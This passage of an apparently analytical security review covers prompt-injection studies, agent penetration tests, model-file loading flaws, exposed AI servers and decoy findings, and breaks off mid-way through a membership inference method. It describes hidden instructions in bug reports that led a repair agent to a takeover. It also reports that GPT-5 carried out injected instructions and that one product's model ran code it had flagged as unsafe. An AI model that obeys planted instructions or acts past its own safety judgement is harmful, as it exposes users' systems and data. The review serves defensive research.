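Dziemian and colleagues ran a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. To succeed, an attack usually had to cause a harmful action and keep any mention of it out of the model's reply to the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models with higher scores on a difficult science test were slightly harder to attack, but the correlation was weak and could be due to chance (r = −0.31, p = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on the test, yet attacks succeeded against Gemini nearly twice as often. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its general ability.

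A newer test gives similarly mixed results. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models 40 computing tasks, such as fixing a program, and hid instructions in the files and other material that the models would read. On average, 19.6% of attacks succeeded. *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) and *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), which used injections from real web pages, also compare models of different sizes.

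| Test | Models, smaller first | Attack success, smaller model | Attack success, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B | 29.9% | 22.0% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Gemma 3 12B and 27B | 18.7% | 13.8% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Qwen2.5 14B and 32B | 20.9% | 25.7% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | GPT-5-Nano and GPT-5 | 8.4% | 26.3% |
| *Readable Before Actionable* | Qwen2.5 7B and 14B (compressed) | 47.0% | 42.5% |
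| *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* | Groups of small and large models | 4.2% | 1.2% |

Even within one model family, whether larger models are easier to attack can depend on the task. Nguyen and colleagues found the larger Gemma 3 model harder to attack. But *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), which studied models that rank search results, found that larger Gemma 3 models were mostly easier to attack.

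Greater ability can make a model easier or harder to attack. GPT-5 often treated an injected instruction as a necessary step and carried it out alongside the user's task, which it completed in 94.3% of the attacked runs. A weak model may resist an attack only because it fails at everything. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* warns that some models appeared safe because they never produced a usable answer. In Nguyen's test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest attack success rate, 3.2%, but only because many of its runs stopped early at a spending limit.

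All these models are older than the strongest ones available at the end of 2026, so the percentages may not apply to current products. The tests do show that a buyer cannot judge a model's resistance to injection by its size or general test scores.

### Tools, data and permissions

To isolate the effect of tools, researchers would have to change only the tools and keep the model, task and attack the same. Nguyen and colleagues did something close to this. In their main test, each agent had a single tool that could run any command. They then repeated 456 successful attacks in Claude Code and Codex CLI, two coding agents that give a model separate tools for separate jobs. Of these attacks, 102 (22%) worked again.

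The change of tools probably explains only part of the drop. Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same models and found that some failed the second time. Some models also performed poorly in the new software. GPT-4o-mini completed only about a fifth of its users' tasks in Claude Code and even fewer in Codex CLI, so some attacks may have failed for the same reason the legitimate tasks did.

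Other choices by the operator affect how often attacks succeed. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, 3.9% of attacks worked when the model received a web page as plain text, compared with 1.1% when it received the page's HTML code, although some of this difference comes from models that could not handle the code. Nguyen and colleagues added explicit instructions to resist injection, which cut the attack success rate from 58.2% to 14.3% on a set of especially vulnerable tasks. The side effects varied, and one model completed noticeably less of its legitimate work.

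Nguyen and colleagues found that models that took more steps on ordinary tasks were also easier to attack, with a correlation of about 0.5. But for any one model, attacks on longer tasks succeeded no more often than attacks on shorter ones. The correlation may therefore reflect some other difference between the models, rather than more contact with outside material.

Permissions determine what happens after an injection succeeds. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes authorised attacks on two commercial agents. One agent read bug reports and suggested software repairs. Anyone allowed to file a report could include instructions that were invisible on the displayed page but present in the text the agent received. The developers had limited the agent to a list of approved commands, but some of these could start other programs.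 The testers used them to take over the agent's environment, and from there they could reach stored copies of other software projects. These case studies have no comparison group, but they show how one hidden message can give an attacker access to data unrelated to the agent's task.

If the insurer removed the assistant's payment tool, no injected instruction could release money through the assistant, whichever model it used. The claim that complexity increases risk is therefore better supported for more channels and privileges than for more parameters, although the support comes more from how the attack works than from controlled measurements.

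Narrowing an agent's permissions also takes additional settings. Eykholt and colleagues examined OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that can run commands on its user's computer. Its owner can set limits for the whole system or for a single agent, session or tool, and complicated rules determine which applies when limits conflict. The researchers warn that this makes mistakes more likely, and that an automated audit can miss them because the settings are valid but don't match what the owner intended.

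## Code audits and vulnerability records

Researchers look for faults in the software people use by reading source code and public records of reported faults. Most recorded faults in machine learning software are ordinary ones, such as careless handling of file names. The more distinctive faults arise mainly where software loads a model file or acts on a model's output.

### Root causes of recorded faults

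Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild*, gathered 4,157 records of faults in open-source software for building and running language models. After removing duplicates, irrelevant entries and records older than ChatGPT, they read the remaining 597 and kept 529, which affected 77 projects. Two researchers then sorted these by root cause.

Faults that could occur in any software made up 431 of the 529 (81.5%). The largest group was path traversal (121 cases), in which a crafted file name gives an outsider access to files in other folders. Wang and colleagues considered the causes of the remaining 98 (18.5%) specific to language models. Of these, 54 came from unsafe handling of material such as model files and datasets, and 24 from programs that trusted a model's output without checking it. Another 16 were familiar problems, mostly weak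 access control, but were counted as specific to language models because they affected tools for managing them. If those 16 were counted as general software faults instead, the share specific to language models would be 15.5%.

Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, applied a stricter test, counting a fault only if the attack requires a language model to do something. Five researchers reviewed 2,888 records for 230 components and found 116 faults related to language models, of which 41 met the test. In 20 of the 41, the software ran code or formulas that the model had written. Just over half of the 41 were rated "critical", the highest severity. This is partly a result of the definition, since a program that runs whatever a model writes can do a great deal of damage.

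Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, used keywords to find 295 security advisories that the code-hosting site GitHub published between January 2025 and January 2026. Of these, 35 concerned packages unrelated to language models. The researchers found no new kinds of coding mistake. The most common mistake was code injection, where a program runs an attacker's text as code.

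They then labelled 100 of the advisories by broader types of risk and gave 37 of them more than one label. In one case, an attacker's text influenced what a model sent to a tool, the software failed to check the model's output, and the tool passed that output to a function that runs commands. Such cases support the argument that faults often lie in the connections between parts of a system. But the risk categories overlap, so some of the 37 may have several labels without involving several failures.

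The most common type of fault also depends on which software researchers examine. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (2025) examined the outside packages that 52 open-source language models rely on. The most common type was denial of service (32.5%), which lets an attacker crash or stall a program.

### Why opening a model file can run code

Many model files use pickle, the Python programming language's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, which can include calls to functions. Python follows these instructions as it loads the file, so whoever wrote the file can run code on the user's computer before the model processes any input. If the ready-made model that the insurer downloaded had contained such a call, its author could have gained access to the machine that held ten years of claims.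 Wang and colleagues counted 28 faults of this kind, more than any other type specific to language models.

Some developers have therefore moved to formats that store a description of the model instead of instructions. In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) examined two tools that advertised safer loading of complete models this way: the "safe mode" of Keras, a library for building neural networks, and Skops, which saves models made with the scikit-learn library. Both describe models in JSON, a plain-text data format. The researchers studied the source code and found six previously unknown flaws, three in each tool, all of which let a crafted file run code of the attacker's choice.

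JSON cannot run anything by itself, but a loader has to turn the names in the file into working parts. Keras did not adequately check what each name referred to, so a file could list a function that starts other programs as a network layer. The developers responded by accepting names from only a few trusted modules. Digregorio and colleagues then found a function in Keras itself that a file could use to switch safe mode off. They also found that Keras ignored the safe-mode setting without warning when loading files in an older format.

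Two of the Skops flaws arose because users approved the types of object in a file, but Skops then used parts of the file that the approval step had not examined when loading it. The third flaw was a function that silently switched to a pickle-based loader if the file was not in the expected format.

Digregorio and colleagues conclude that a file's format matters less than how much the file can make the loader do. ONNX, a format that describes a model with a limited set of mathematical operations, gives an attacker much less to exploit. But it cannot represent every model and is suited to running models rather than training them further, so it would not have met the insurer's needs.

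People also disagreed about whether one of the flaws was a vulnerability. Google's security team marked the flaw involving older Keras files "Won't Fix (Infeasible)" and said it no longer regarded safe mode as a security boundary. The Keras developers fixed it anyway, and it received a CVE. There is a similar dispute about Ray, a system for spreading work across many computers.

The name "safe mode" seems to reassure users. Digregorio and colleagues surveyed 53 people who had loaded or shared models. Of these, 44 worried that a model might run unwanted code with safe mode off, but only eight worried about this with it on. The researchers recruited this small sample through social media and personal contacts.

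Automatic scanners offer limited help. Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, scans uploaded files and labels them. Several weeks after the six flaws became public, Digregorio and colleagues uploaded a file that exploited each one. The site labelled three "Unsafe" and two "Safe", and never finished scanning the sixth. It also labelled harmless Keras models "Unsafe" because they contained a type of layer that can hold custom code.

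### Models that come with their own code

Some models need extra code to load, because their designs include new components that standard software does not recognise. The user has to set an option such as `trust_remote_code`, which tells the software to download Python files from the model's page and run them. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, searched five hosting platforms and found about 45,000 model repositories that run code this way. These included 1.74% of the more than two million repositories on Hugging Face and every repository on two small platforms, PyTorch Hub and OpenMMLab.

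The researchers first removed files that would not run during loading, which left 67,009 of 128,487. They then applied four scanning tools. The results for Hugging Face show how little a raw count of alerts reveals:

| Tool | Repositories with an alert | Most common alert | Share of the tool's alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 7.7% | An "assert" statement, which stops the program if a condition is false | 78% |
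| Semgrep | 4.6% | Use of the NumPy library in PyTorch code | 42% |
| CodeQL | 5.2% | Possible leak of a secret through the time a comparison takes | 98% |
| YARA | 7.0% | Signature of a 3D graphics file format | 83% |

Bandit identifies assert statements correctly, but they are rarely dangerous. The timing alerts are probably also of little importance, because code that loads a model seldom compares an outsider's guess with a secret. Semgrep's 1,557 alerts for pickle and 494 for a function that runs text as code, its other common alerts, are more worrying. YARA searches for known malicious patterns, and Siddiq and colleagues found no clear evidence of malware in its results. Their study therefore shows how often users have to trust a model's author, but it does not measure how often authors abuse that trust. Digregorio and colleagues cite separate research that found 91 malicious models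 on Hugging Face in three months.

Of the five platforms, only Hugging Face documents automatic security scans. OpenMMLab relies on its maintainers to review contributions, and none of the five isolates the code while a model loads. Siddiq and colleagues also read more than 600 online discussions and found that some developers wrongly believed `trust_remote_code` only lets the software read a model's metadata.

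### How one unsafe design spread

Pickle is also dangerous when programs use it to exchange messages. Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ*, a report from November 2025, describes how this practice spread among inference servers. In 2024 the company's researchers noticed that Meta's Llama Stack used a function from ZeroMQ, a messaging library, that unpacks every incoming message with pickle. The server did not check who had sent the message, so anyone who could reach the connection could run code on the server, much as they could with a malicious model file.

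Oligo's researchers found nearly the same code in vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server. The clearest evidence of copying involves vLLM, an open-source inference server. SGLang's vulnerable file opens with the words "Adapted from vLLM" and contains the same unsafe step, and Modular's developers borrowed from both projects. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* (2025) describes the flaw in Meta's code as the root cause of all these flaws. But Oligo's report does not identify a copied file that links Meta's code to vLLM's, and Meta's and vLLM's developers may have chosen the same function independently.

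The code did what its programmers intended, so this was a design flaw. As with a shared template of settings, one poor decision reappeared in several products. The repairs did not spread in the same way:

- In October 2024, Meta replaced pickle with JSON.
- In May 2025, vLLM made a newer, safe engine its default, and NVIDIA added a check that messages were authentic.
- In June 2025, Modular replaced pickle with another data format.
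- When Oligo published its report, SGLang had only incomplete fixes, and Sarathi-Serve, a research server from Microsoft, was still vulnerable.

Oligo sells software that detects such attacks, so it has a commercial interest in stressing the danger. But the developers' repairs confirm that the flaws were real.

### Misuse of machine learning services

Companies can also make mistakes when they build software around a model that someone else runs. *MLmisFinder* (Ben Amor, Selvanayagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that searches source code for seven ways of misusing machine learning services from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The researchers ran it on 817 public projects. To test its accuracy, three people checked a random sample of 107 projects by hand and found 340 misuses. On average, 96.7% of the program's alerts were correct, and it found 97% of the misuses.

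| Misuse | Share of the 817 projects | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Not monitoring data drift (changes in the incoming data over time) | 98% | The model becomes less accurate and nobody notices |
| Not checking that training and test data have the same structure | 97% | Missing or unexpected fields lead to false outputs |
| Sending items one at a time when the service accepts batches | 48% | Slower processing and higher bills |
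| Not handling the service's request limits | 36% | The service starts rejecting requests |
| Not setting a rule for when training should stop | 24% | Wasted computing time and a model that fits its training data too closely |
| Not saving progress during training | 17% | A crash forces training to start again |
| Misreading the model's output | 1.5% | The application acts on a wrong conclusion |

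Ben Amor and colleagues chose these misuses for their effects on quality, cost and maintenance, but four of them also matter for security. If the insurer did not monitor drift, it could overlook a wave of invented claims written to score below 0.2. If it did not check the structure of its data, a renamed field could corrupt the scores without causing an error. An attacker who used up the insurer's request limit could block the chat assistant for everyone else. Misreading outputs leads to false conclusions. For example, one Google service returns both the direction and the strength of the feeling in a text, and a program that reads only the direction can mistake a weak opinion for a strong one.

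The figures of 98% and 97% may overstate the problem. The program reports missing drift monitoring whenever it finds no monitoring library in the code, but a company may monitor drift elsewhere, such as in its cloud provider's control panel. The human reviewers read the same code, so their agreement with the program does not show that monitoring is absent. Some projects may not need structure checks because they use simple, standard datasets. Misread outputs are harder to detect. The program missed about a quarter of them in the sample, so the true rate may be above 1.5%. When Ben Amor and colleagues ran an older detection tool on part of the sample, only 17.3% of its alerts were correct.

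### Penetration tests of commercial agents

The studies so far relied on open-source code. Penetration tests by Eykholt and colleagues show that commercial products can have similar weaknesses, although two tests are too few to show how common these are. After taking over the agent that suggested software repairs, the testers asked its developers what protection they had relied on. The developers said that a project owner who sent the agent a bug report consented to everything it then did. But the owner could not see the instructions hidden in the report.

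The developers had also assumed that their existing cloud security was sufficient because it had protected ordinary applications. It did not flag the attack because the commands came from a trusted internal service. The agent was open to the public and gave detailed replies to failed attempts, so attackers could refine an attack on a project of their own before trying it on someone else's.

The second product let customers design agents and write Python tools for them. Running code was an intended feature, so the weakness was what that code could access. The code ran in a container, which is meant to isolate a program from the rest of the machine. This container allowed unrestricted outgoing internet connections and held security certificates and the addresses of internal services. Files also remained after a session ended, so one customer might have been able to read another's files.

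A safer model would not have solved these problems. The model in the second product identified one requested program as possibly unsafe, but wrote and ran it anyway. Customers could also run their tools from a debugging page without involving the model. Someone who inspected only the agent's source code might have missed the container's faults, because they depended on how the makers had configured its environment.

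Eykholt and colleagues argue that agents have become too complex for typical developers to secure, and that researchers should supply ready-made protections. Their test results are consistent with a shortage of expertise, but the study did not measure what the developers knew or compare those developers with a better-trained team.

### What the records leave out

Misconfigurations such as the insurer's open management port rarely receive a CVE, because the software itself works as its makers intended. A missing login check can receive one if the flaw is in the product itself, and at least six of the 100 advisories that Shifat and colleagues labelled involved this fault. These records therefore cannot show whether coding mistakes or wrong settings cause more trouble. They also do not show how many servers still run a faulty version, since counting those requires internet scans.

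Known faults in a product may persist without a CVE entry, and Oligo Security calls these "shadow vulnerabilities". Even when an entry exists, the fault's severity may still be unclear. The Hacker News lists two severity scores for Meta's messaging flaw, 6.3 and 9.3 out of 10. GitHub's advisories have no field for whether a language model played a part, so Shifat and colleagues had to work this out by hand.

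Totals depend heavily on what researchers count. Ma and colleagues counted 41 faults, while *On Security Weaknesses and Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning Systems* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2024) covers 3,049 in tools such as TensorFlow and PyTorch. Counts also rise when more people look for faults. Of the 529 faults that Wang and colleagues analysed, 348 came from huntr, a website that pays people to find flaws in machine learning software. Keras's safe mode had no CVEs before Digregorio and colleagues began their work, and Keras's model-loading code received four in 2025.

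This makes it hard to use the records to test whether complexity causes faults. Wang and colleagues found an average of 10 recorded faults per project in user-facing applications and 2.3 in model-serving software. The applications may be less secure or just easier to test, and the averages do not account for a project's size, age or popularity. The low figure for model-serving software is not reassuring, because Oligo found the same critical flaw in several such programs.

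## Internet scans and decoy servers

Internet scans have found hundreds of thousands of publicly reachable machine learning services, some of which require no login. Decoy servers show that attackers are looking for such services. The scan totals are given as exact figures but are only rough estimates.

### How a scan recognises a service

Every machine on the public internet has an address, and each program on it that accepts connections uses a numbered port. *Censys* (Durumeric, Clark and colleagues, 2025) describes how the scanning company of the same name finds these programs in two stages. Its computers first send about 26.5 million short connection requests a second to combinations of address and port, and record which ones reply. They then exchange data with each program that replied and compare its answers with about 10,000 known patterns. Ollama, a popular program for running language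 models on one's own computer, is easy to recognise because it normally uses port 11434 and replies with the words "Ollama is running".

Many researchers search data from scanning companies instead of scanning the internet themselves. In *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, Hou, Han and colleagues (2025) searched for 15 tools in the search engine FOFA by port number, page title and similar features. The security company Intruder found about two million hosts through public logs of the certificates that websites use for encryption.

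A scan examines a deployment only from the outside. It would find the insurer's open management port, but not the lookup tool that can open any customer's claim.

### What the main scans found

Hou and colleagues found 320,102 services in April 2025, of which 155,423 were Ollama servers. More than 40% of the services used unencrypted HTTP, so anyone on the route could read or change the messages. For most of the tools, the researchers then sent requests without a login to a sample of servers. Of 384 Ollama servers, 309 (80%) answered at least one request. The share was 14% for Jupyter Notebook, a programming tool, and under 3% each for vLLM and Open WebUI, a web page for chatting with models.

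Among the Ollama servers, 289 responded to a request for their list of models, 220 responded to a request to generate text, and 109 responded at the address for deleting a model. The researchers sent only harmless requests, so those 109 responses do not prove that a stranger could have deleted anything.

SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a January 2026 report on a joint project with Censys, counts 175,108 Ollama hosts in 130 countries over 293 days. About 48% advertised that their models could use tools. SentinelLABS considers open hosts with tools the most serious risk it found, since a stranger might use them to run code or read internal documents. But a model's tool requests have no effect unless a connected program carries them out, and advertised tool support does not show that such a program is connected.

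Intruder ran a more direct test, which it described in The Hacker News in May 2026. It sent "Hello" to more than 5,200 Ollama servers that listed a connected model, and 31% answered. One reply described an assistant connected to cloud management systems. Intruder also identified 518 models that passed requests to well-known models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, so the owner could be billed for a stranger's questions. On more than 90 installations of agent-building software, outsiders could see and change the agents' instructions.

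The share that answered Intruder is lower than the 57% of Hou's sample that responded to a request for text. The two groups used different criteria, since Intruder counted a server only if a model actually answered, and they found their servers in different ways. A server with a certificate may be more likely to require a proper login, although neither group tested this.

In the most recent large count, Censys (2026) found that exposed AI infrastructure grew by 63% in nine months. Censys counted 164,088 addresses in October 2025 and 267,915 in July 2026, across 44 products, according to Help Net Security's *The internet’s attack surface moves at very different speeds* (2026). The largest group, 113,926, ran n8n, a program that connects applications and AI agents and stores the credentials for each. *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Censys could read the version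 number on 89% of these servers, and that 76% of those ran a version with at least one critical flaw.

The total rose by about 104,000, and a single new product, the assistant OpenClaw, may explain about half of that growth. *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Censys found more than 54,000 exposed OpenClaw control panels. None of these could have been in the October count, because OpenClaw had no control panel until January 2026.

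Monitoring software can also be open to strangers. In October 2026, Cybernews' *Nvidia monitoring bug could have knocked AI offline* reported that the security company Lava had found more than 2,000 servers running Nvidia's DCGM Exporter without a login. This tool shows which graphics processors a machine has, how busy they are, how much power they draw and what errors occur. An outsider could therefore work out what equipment about 300 organisations owned and how heavily they used it.

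The tool also had a flaw that let outsiders crash it and possibly slow the AI work on the same machine. Nvidia has fixed the flaw, but operators may still have to restrict access to the port to keep the measurements private.

### The setting that opens an Ollama server

A program that accepts network requests needs a setting for which address to listen on. Every computer uses the address 127.0.0.1 to refer to itself, so a program that listens there accepts requests only from the same machine. A program that listens on 0.0.0.0 accepts requests through all of the machine's network connections. If one of those leads to the public internet and no firewall blocks the port, anyone online can send the program a request.

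Ollama does not require a password by default. This does little harm while it listens on 127.0.0.1, which is reachable only from the same machine, but if the operator changes that one setting to 0.0.0.0, anyone who can reach the server over the network can use it.

Sources disagree about Ollama's default address. Hou and colleagues describe Ollama as open to the public by default. SentinelLABS gives the default as 127.0.0.1, as do Hammouchi and Lenzini (2026) in *InferD*, who add that Ollama tells operators in its documentation to use 0.0.0.0 when several people need to share a server.

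Containers may explain some of the disagreement. A container normally has its own 127.0.0.1, which nothing outside the container can reach, so server software in a container usually has to listen on 0.0.0.0 to be useful. Whether outsiders can reach the server then depends on how the operator connects the container's port to the machine's network. Hou and colleagues list container networking among the ways a service becomes public while its operator still thinks it is local.

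Hammouchi and Lenzini argue that this kind of exposure comes from design assumptions as well as carelessness. Makers of AI server software often assume it will run on a trusted network and leave the operator to isolate it. For example, the control page of the computing system Ray has no login by design, because its makers expect a firewall to protect it. If the operator doesn't provide one, the page is predictably exposed. Intruder's review of source code supports this argument. It found that many projects leave authentication off by default, and many put a new user straight into an account with full control. Qdrant's default for self-hosted databases follows the same pattern.

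The argument applies less well to an Ollama server installed directly on a machine, which stays closed until someone opens it. Some operators may have followed the instructions for sharing, and others may have meant to offer a model to the public, but a scan cannot show which. Still, an operator who opens a server to colleagues may not have decided to open it to everyone.

A scan also can't show what operators knew. Bob Rudis, who leads research at the security company GreyNoise, told IT Brew that companies leave models open so that employees can reach them easily, and probably don't know that attackers can find them. This would fit a shortage of expertise, but it is his impression rather than a measurement.

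### What attackers did to decoys

Hammouchi and Lenzini built a decoy, also called InferD, that imitates 14 services, including Ollama, vLLM and Qdrant. It answers with prepared replies, records each request and never runs anything a visitor sends. They ran it on one server for eight weeks between May and July 2026. The first requests arrived within hours, and the server received 24,192 requests in total from 2,342 addresses.

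About 71% of the addresses sent only one request, and 64% of all requests were only for the front page or the list of models. Many addresses belonged to known scanning companies.

The first visitor to a new AI server may be a company mapping the internet. When Durumeric and colleagues set up 100 ordinary decoys in September 2024, half of the first visits from the scanning company Censys came within 5.7 hours, while Shodan, another scanning company, typically took about two and a half days. Early contact shows how quickly someone can find a server, but not how quickly anyone attacks it, though the two are connected because attackers also search these companies' results.

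Attempts to exploit newly published flaws are better evidence of how quickly attackers act. Zenity Labs' *What You Don’t Know Can Hurt You* describes several that reached the lab's decoys within a day of the flaws being published. An operator who installs updates once a month would be too late to block these attempts.

Many attackers wanted credentials. Three addresses sent 601 requests to InferD's imitation of LiteLLM, a gateway. Each request carried a program that searched for about 80 named credentials, including those for OpenAI, Anthropic and several cloud and payment companies. A second version appeared three days after the first and covered more cloud systems, so someone was still improving it. The program was built to return what it found inside an ordinary-looking reply, so a company that watched only for suspicious outgoing connections would miss the theft.

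Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*, published in August 2026, describes similar attacks on the company's LiteLLM decoys. The intruders took the master key from the running program's memory because it was not in any file. They must have known the software well or used a tool written by someone who did. As with the insurer's gateway, one successful attack could have exposed the keys to every connected model.

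Other attackers wanted to use models without paying. GreyNoise and the SANS Institute, a training organisation, both found visitors asking how many states there are in the United States. According to IT Brew, the question came up about 27,000 times. The question is harmless, but any answer shows that a model is available, and the answer's wording helps identify which one. Rudis thinks brokers could sell access to models found this way. Zenity Labs saw attackers run their own agents on its decoy models, in one case to attack a live website.

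Wiz found attackers running a similar check on gateways that still had their default master key. They asked the model behind the gateway for its name, which would help them decide whether to steal the key, use the model or move on. Some also installed cryptocurrency miners and hid one in a folder named after an AI coding tool, where an administrator might not notice it.

The evidence on prompt injection is weaker. Wiz reports that attackers used planted instructions to make agents run commands on several decoys. Wiz recorded the commands but not the instructions, and reconstructed a likely example of them from published techniques.

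Decoys probably miss the most skilled attackers. InferD cannot reason, so a visitor can expose it by asking a question with a checkable answer. Nobody used the keys that Hammouchi and Lenzini had planted, and no agent carried out a longer series of actions. Hammouchi and Lenzini note that eight weeks on one server cannot represent the whole internet. Wiz and Zenity Labs ran larger sets of decoys but do not give attack totals, so their reports show what attackers do but not how often. Incident reports cover attacks on real victims.

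### How far to trust the counts

The number of servers open during a year is much larger than the number open on one day. SentinelLABS saw 36% of its 175,108 hosts only once, while 13% of the hosts produced about 76% of all observations. Some hosts that appeared briefly may be machines also counted under another address, since many internet providers periodically change their customers' addresses.

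The project made 7.23 million observations in 293 days, or about 24,700 a day. If it recorded each open host roughly once a day, around 25,000 hosts were open at any given time, a seventh of the headline figure. An article on longform.social (2026), based on one individual's research, estimates that 25,000 to 30,000 were open on 11 May 2026.

Hou's figures imply that about 125,000 Ollama servers were open in April 2025, if 80% of 155,423 answered requests. That is five times the estimate from SentinelLABS's data for much the same period. Duplicate records could explain part of the gap. Durumeric and colleagues checked a sample of FOFA's records in August 2024 and found that more than a third were duplicates and only about 20% were accurate. Those figures cover services of every kind, and the high response rate shows that most of the Ollama records were current. But it does not rule out duplicates,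 because a working server would answer requests sent using any of its records.

Out-of-date records may also have lowered the response rates of some tools. Hou and colleagues suggest that low rates reflect stricter protection, and some servers did refuse access, but others may have gone offline.

Two addresses account for 6,206 of the services in Hou's data, about 2% of the total, and these entries look especially doubtful. Hou and colleagues think someone produced these installations from a template. The addresses could also belong to the kind of machine Durumeric and colleagues found, which gives nearly identical replies on every port. Such machines made up 0.2% of the hosts in their test scan, but across all ports they produced more apparent services than all the genuine hosts together.

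Scanners can also mislabel services. Shodan reported about 216,000 devices running CODESYS, an industrial control system, but Durumeric and colleagues could confirm only 2,600. Shodan had searched one port for pages containing the words "operating" and "system". Hou and colleagues may have a similar problem with the chat program Jan, which they identified partly by the word "Jan" in a page title, since "Jan" is also a first name and an abbreviation for January. They counted 28,445 Jan services, and only five of the 380 they sampled answered a request. They checked some results by hand but give no error rate.

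Even when a scan labels software correctly, it can be unclear whether that software counts as AI. Hou's total includes more than 24,000 Jupyter Notebooks, which people use for all kinds of programming. n8n makes up 43% of Censys's July total, but it began as a general automation program, and many companies may use it without AI.

Decoys also add to the totals. The decoy InferD sends scanners the same replies it sends attackers, which are those expected from an Ollama server. It could appear up to 14 times in a count of services. Neither Hou and colleagues nor SentinelLABS estimated how many decoys they counted.

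Counts of a single product can differ widely, as with the OpenClaw figures from Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* (2026), a second article on longform.social (2026), Help Net Security and Sabin.

| Date in 2026 | Who counted | Exposed OpenClaw installations |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Censys | 21,639 |
| February | SecurityScorecard | 135,000 |
| 31 March | Censys | 63,070 |
| 7 April | Censys | 85,478 |
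| July | Censys | More than 54,000 |

SecurityScorecard, a company that rates other companies' security, published a peak figure more than twice Censys's count for the end of March. Some of the difference could be real, because people were installing and removing OpenClaw quickly. But Censys's count rose by more than a third in one week, which suggests a change of method may also have contributed.

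Censys has revised other figures too. In a preview of its annual report, Censys (2026) gave totals of about 183,000 and 294,000 for AI software, a growth rate of 61%. The final totals are roughly a tenth lower, but the growth rate hardly changed, at 63%. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reported an early count of 138,000 industrial control systems, which Censys later cut to 134,000 because some were probably not real. A trend measured by one company with a constant method is therefore more reliable than any single total.

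Scans can also undercount. Durumeric and colleagues estimate that Censys detects 98% of services on the ten busiest ports but only 62% across all ports. A scan may miss an Ollama server that its operator has moved to an unusual port, though the move doesn't make the server any safer.

### From exposed to exploitable

A server that answers a scanner may still be secure. Most of the OpenClaw installations that Censys found in January required an access token, which works like a password. Sabin notes that Censys's findings do not establish whether attackers could exploit the exposed systems. The 76% figure for n8n is based on version numbers, which do not show whether a stranger can reach the faulty part of the software. Some of the flaws can be exploited only with particular settings, but excluding those flaws lowers the figure only to 75.9%.

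A server's reply to an intruder's greeting is stronger evidence, because it shows that a stranger can use the model without exploiting any further flaw. The reply proves unauthorised use of computing power but not access to private data, which depends on what the operator has connected.

Commercial interests may influence how companies present such results. Censys, Wiz and Intruder all sell products that find exposed systems, and Durumeric and colleagues compared their own company with its competitors. The two university studies also found unprotected services and attackers looking for them, so it is unlikely that the companies invented the problem. The studies are weaker evidence of its size, because one relied on FOFA's records and the other on a single server.

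### Comparisons with other software

Intruder claims that AI infrastructure was more vulnerable, exposed and misconfigured than any other software it had investigated, but it gives no figures for the other software. None of these studies compares AI products with other products of the same age, which matters because new software often has immature security and inexperienced users.

Censys comes closest to comparing AI software with other systems. Exposed AI software grew by 63% in nine months, while exposed industrial control systems grew by about 4% in two and a half years. But many industrial systems are decades old, whereas a product released in January starts from zero, so its count can only rise. Older software also remains exposed in far greater numbers. VPNCentral's *Nearly 6 million internet-facing FTP servers remain exposed in 2026, Censys warns* (2026) gives a count 22 times the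 total for AI software, even though exposure of FTP, a file transfer method from the 1970s, has fallen by 40% since 2024.

Slow updating also happens outside AI. Help Net Security reports that owners of Cleo's file transfer software upgraded at a median rate of 1.9% a month until critical flaws became public and criminals began exploiting them. The typical n8n server was about four months behind the latest version. People had found so many critical flaws in the preceding months that this delay left most n8n servers vulnerable, so their vulnerability reflects the pace of discovery as well as neglect by operators.

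A fairer test would use one scanner and one definition of exposure to compare AI tools with databases or automation programs of similar popularity. It could measure the share of installations that anyone can access without a login two years after release. If the AI tools did worse, their newness could not be the reason.

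## Experiments on settings that let outsiders infer hidden data, rightly or wrongly

A server that requires a login and has no known flaws can still leak information through its ordinary answers. How much it leaks depends on settings such as how precisely it reports scores and whether customers share a cache. In experiments, outsiders have learned about training data, other customers' questions and the model itself. But many of the conclusions they could draw would be wrong, especially about training data.

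### How membership inference works

In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) tested membership inference (deciding whether a record was in the training data) on classifiers trained with commercial services from Google and Amazon. One of their datasets held hospital discharge records, where membership alone reveals that someone was a patient.

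The simplest attack relies on models being more confident about records they were trained on, and flags every record above a single confidence threshold. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) tested this on an image classifier. The attack was right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But of the 1% of images it rated most likely to be in the training data, only 48% were. Some images are so easy to classify that a model is confident about them whether or not it was trained on them.

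Carlini and colleagues therefore developed a likelihood-ratio test, which judges each record by its own standard. An outsider could apply it to a neighbour's genuine burst-pipe claim as follows:

1. He collects similar claims and trains many classifiers of his own, called shadow models. Half of them learn from the neighbour's claim and half do not.
2. He notes each shadow model's confidence, p, in the correct answer for that claim. He converts it to log(p/(1 − p)), because these values roughly follow a bell curve.
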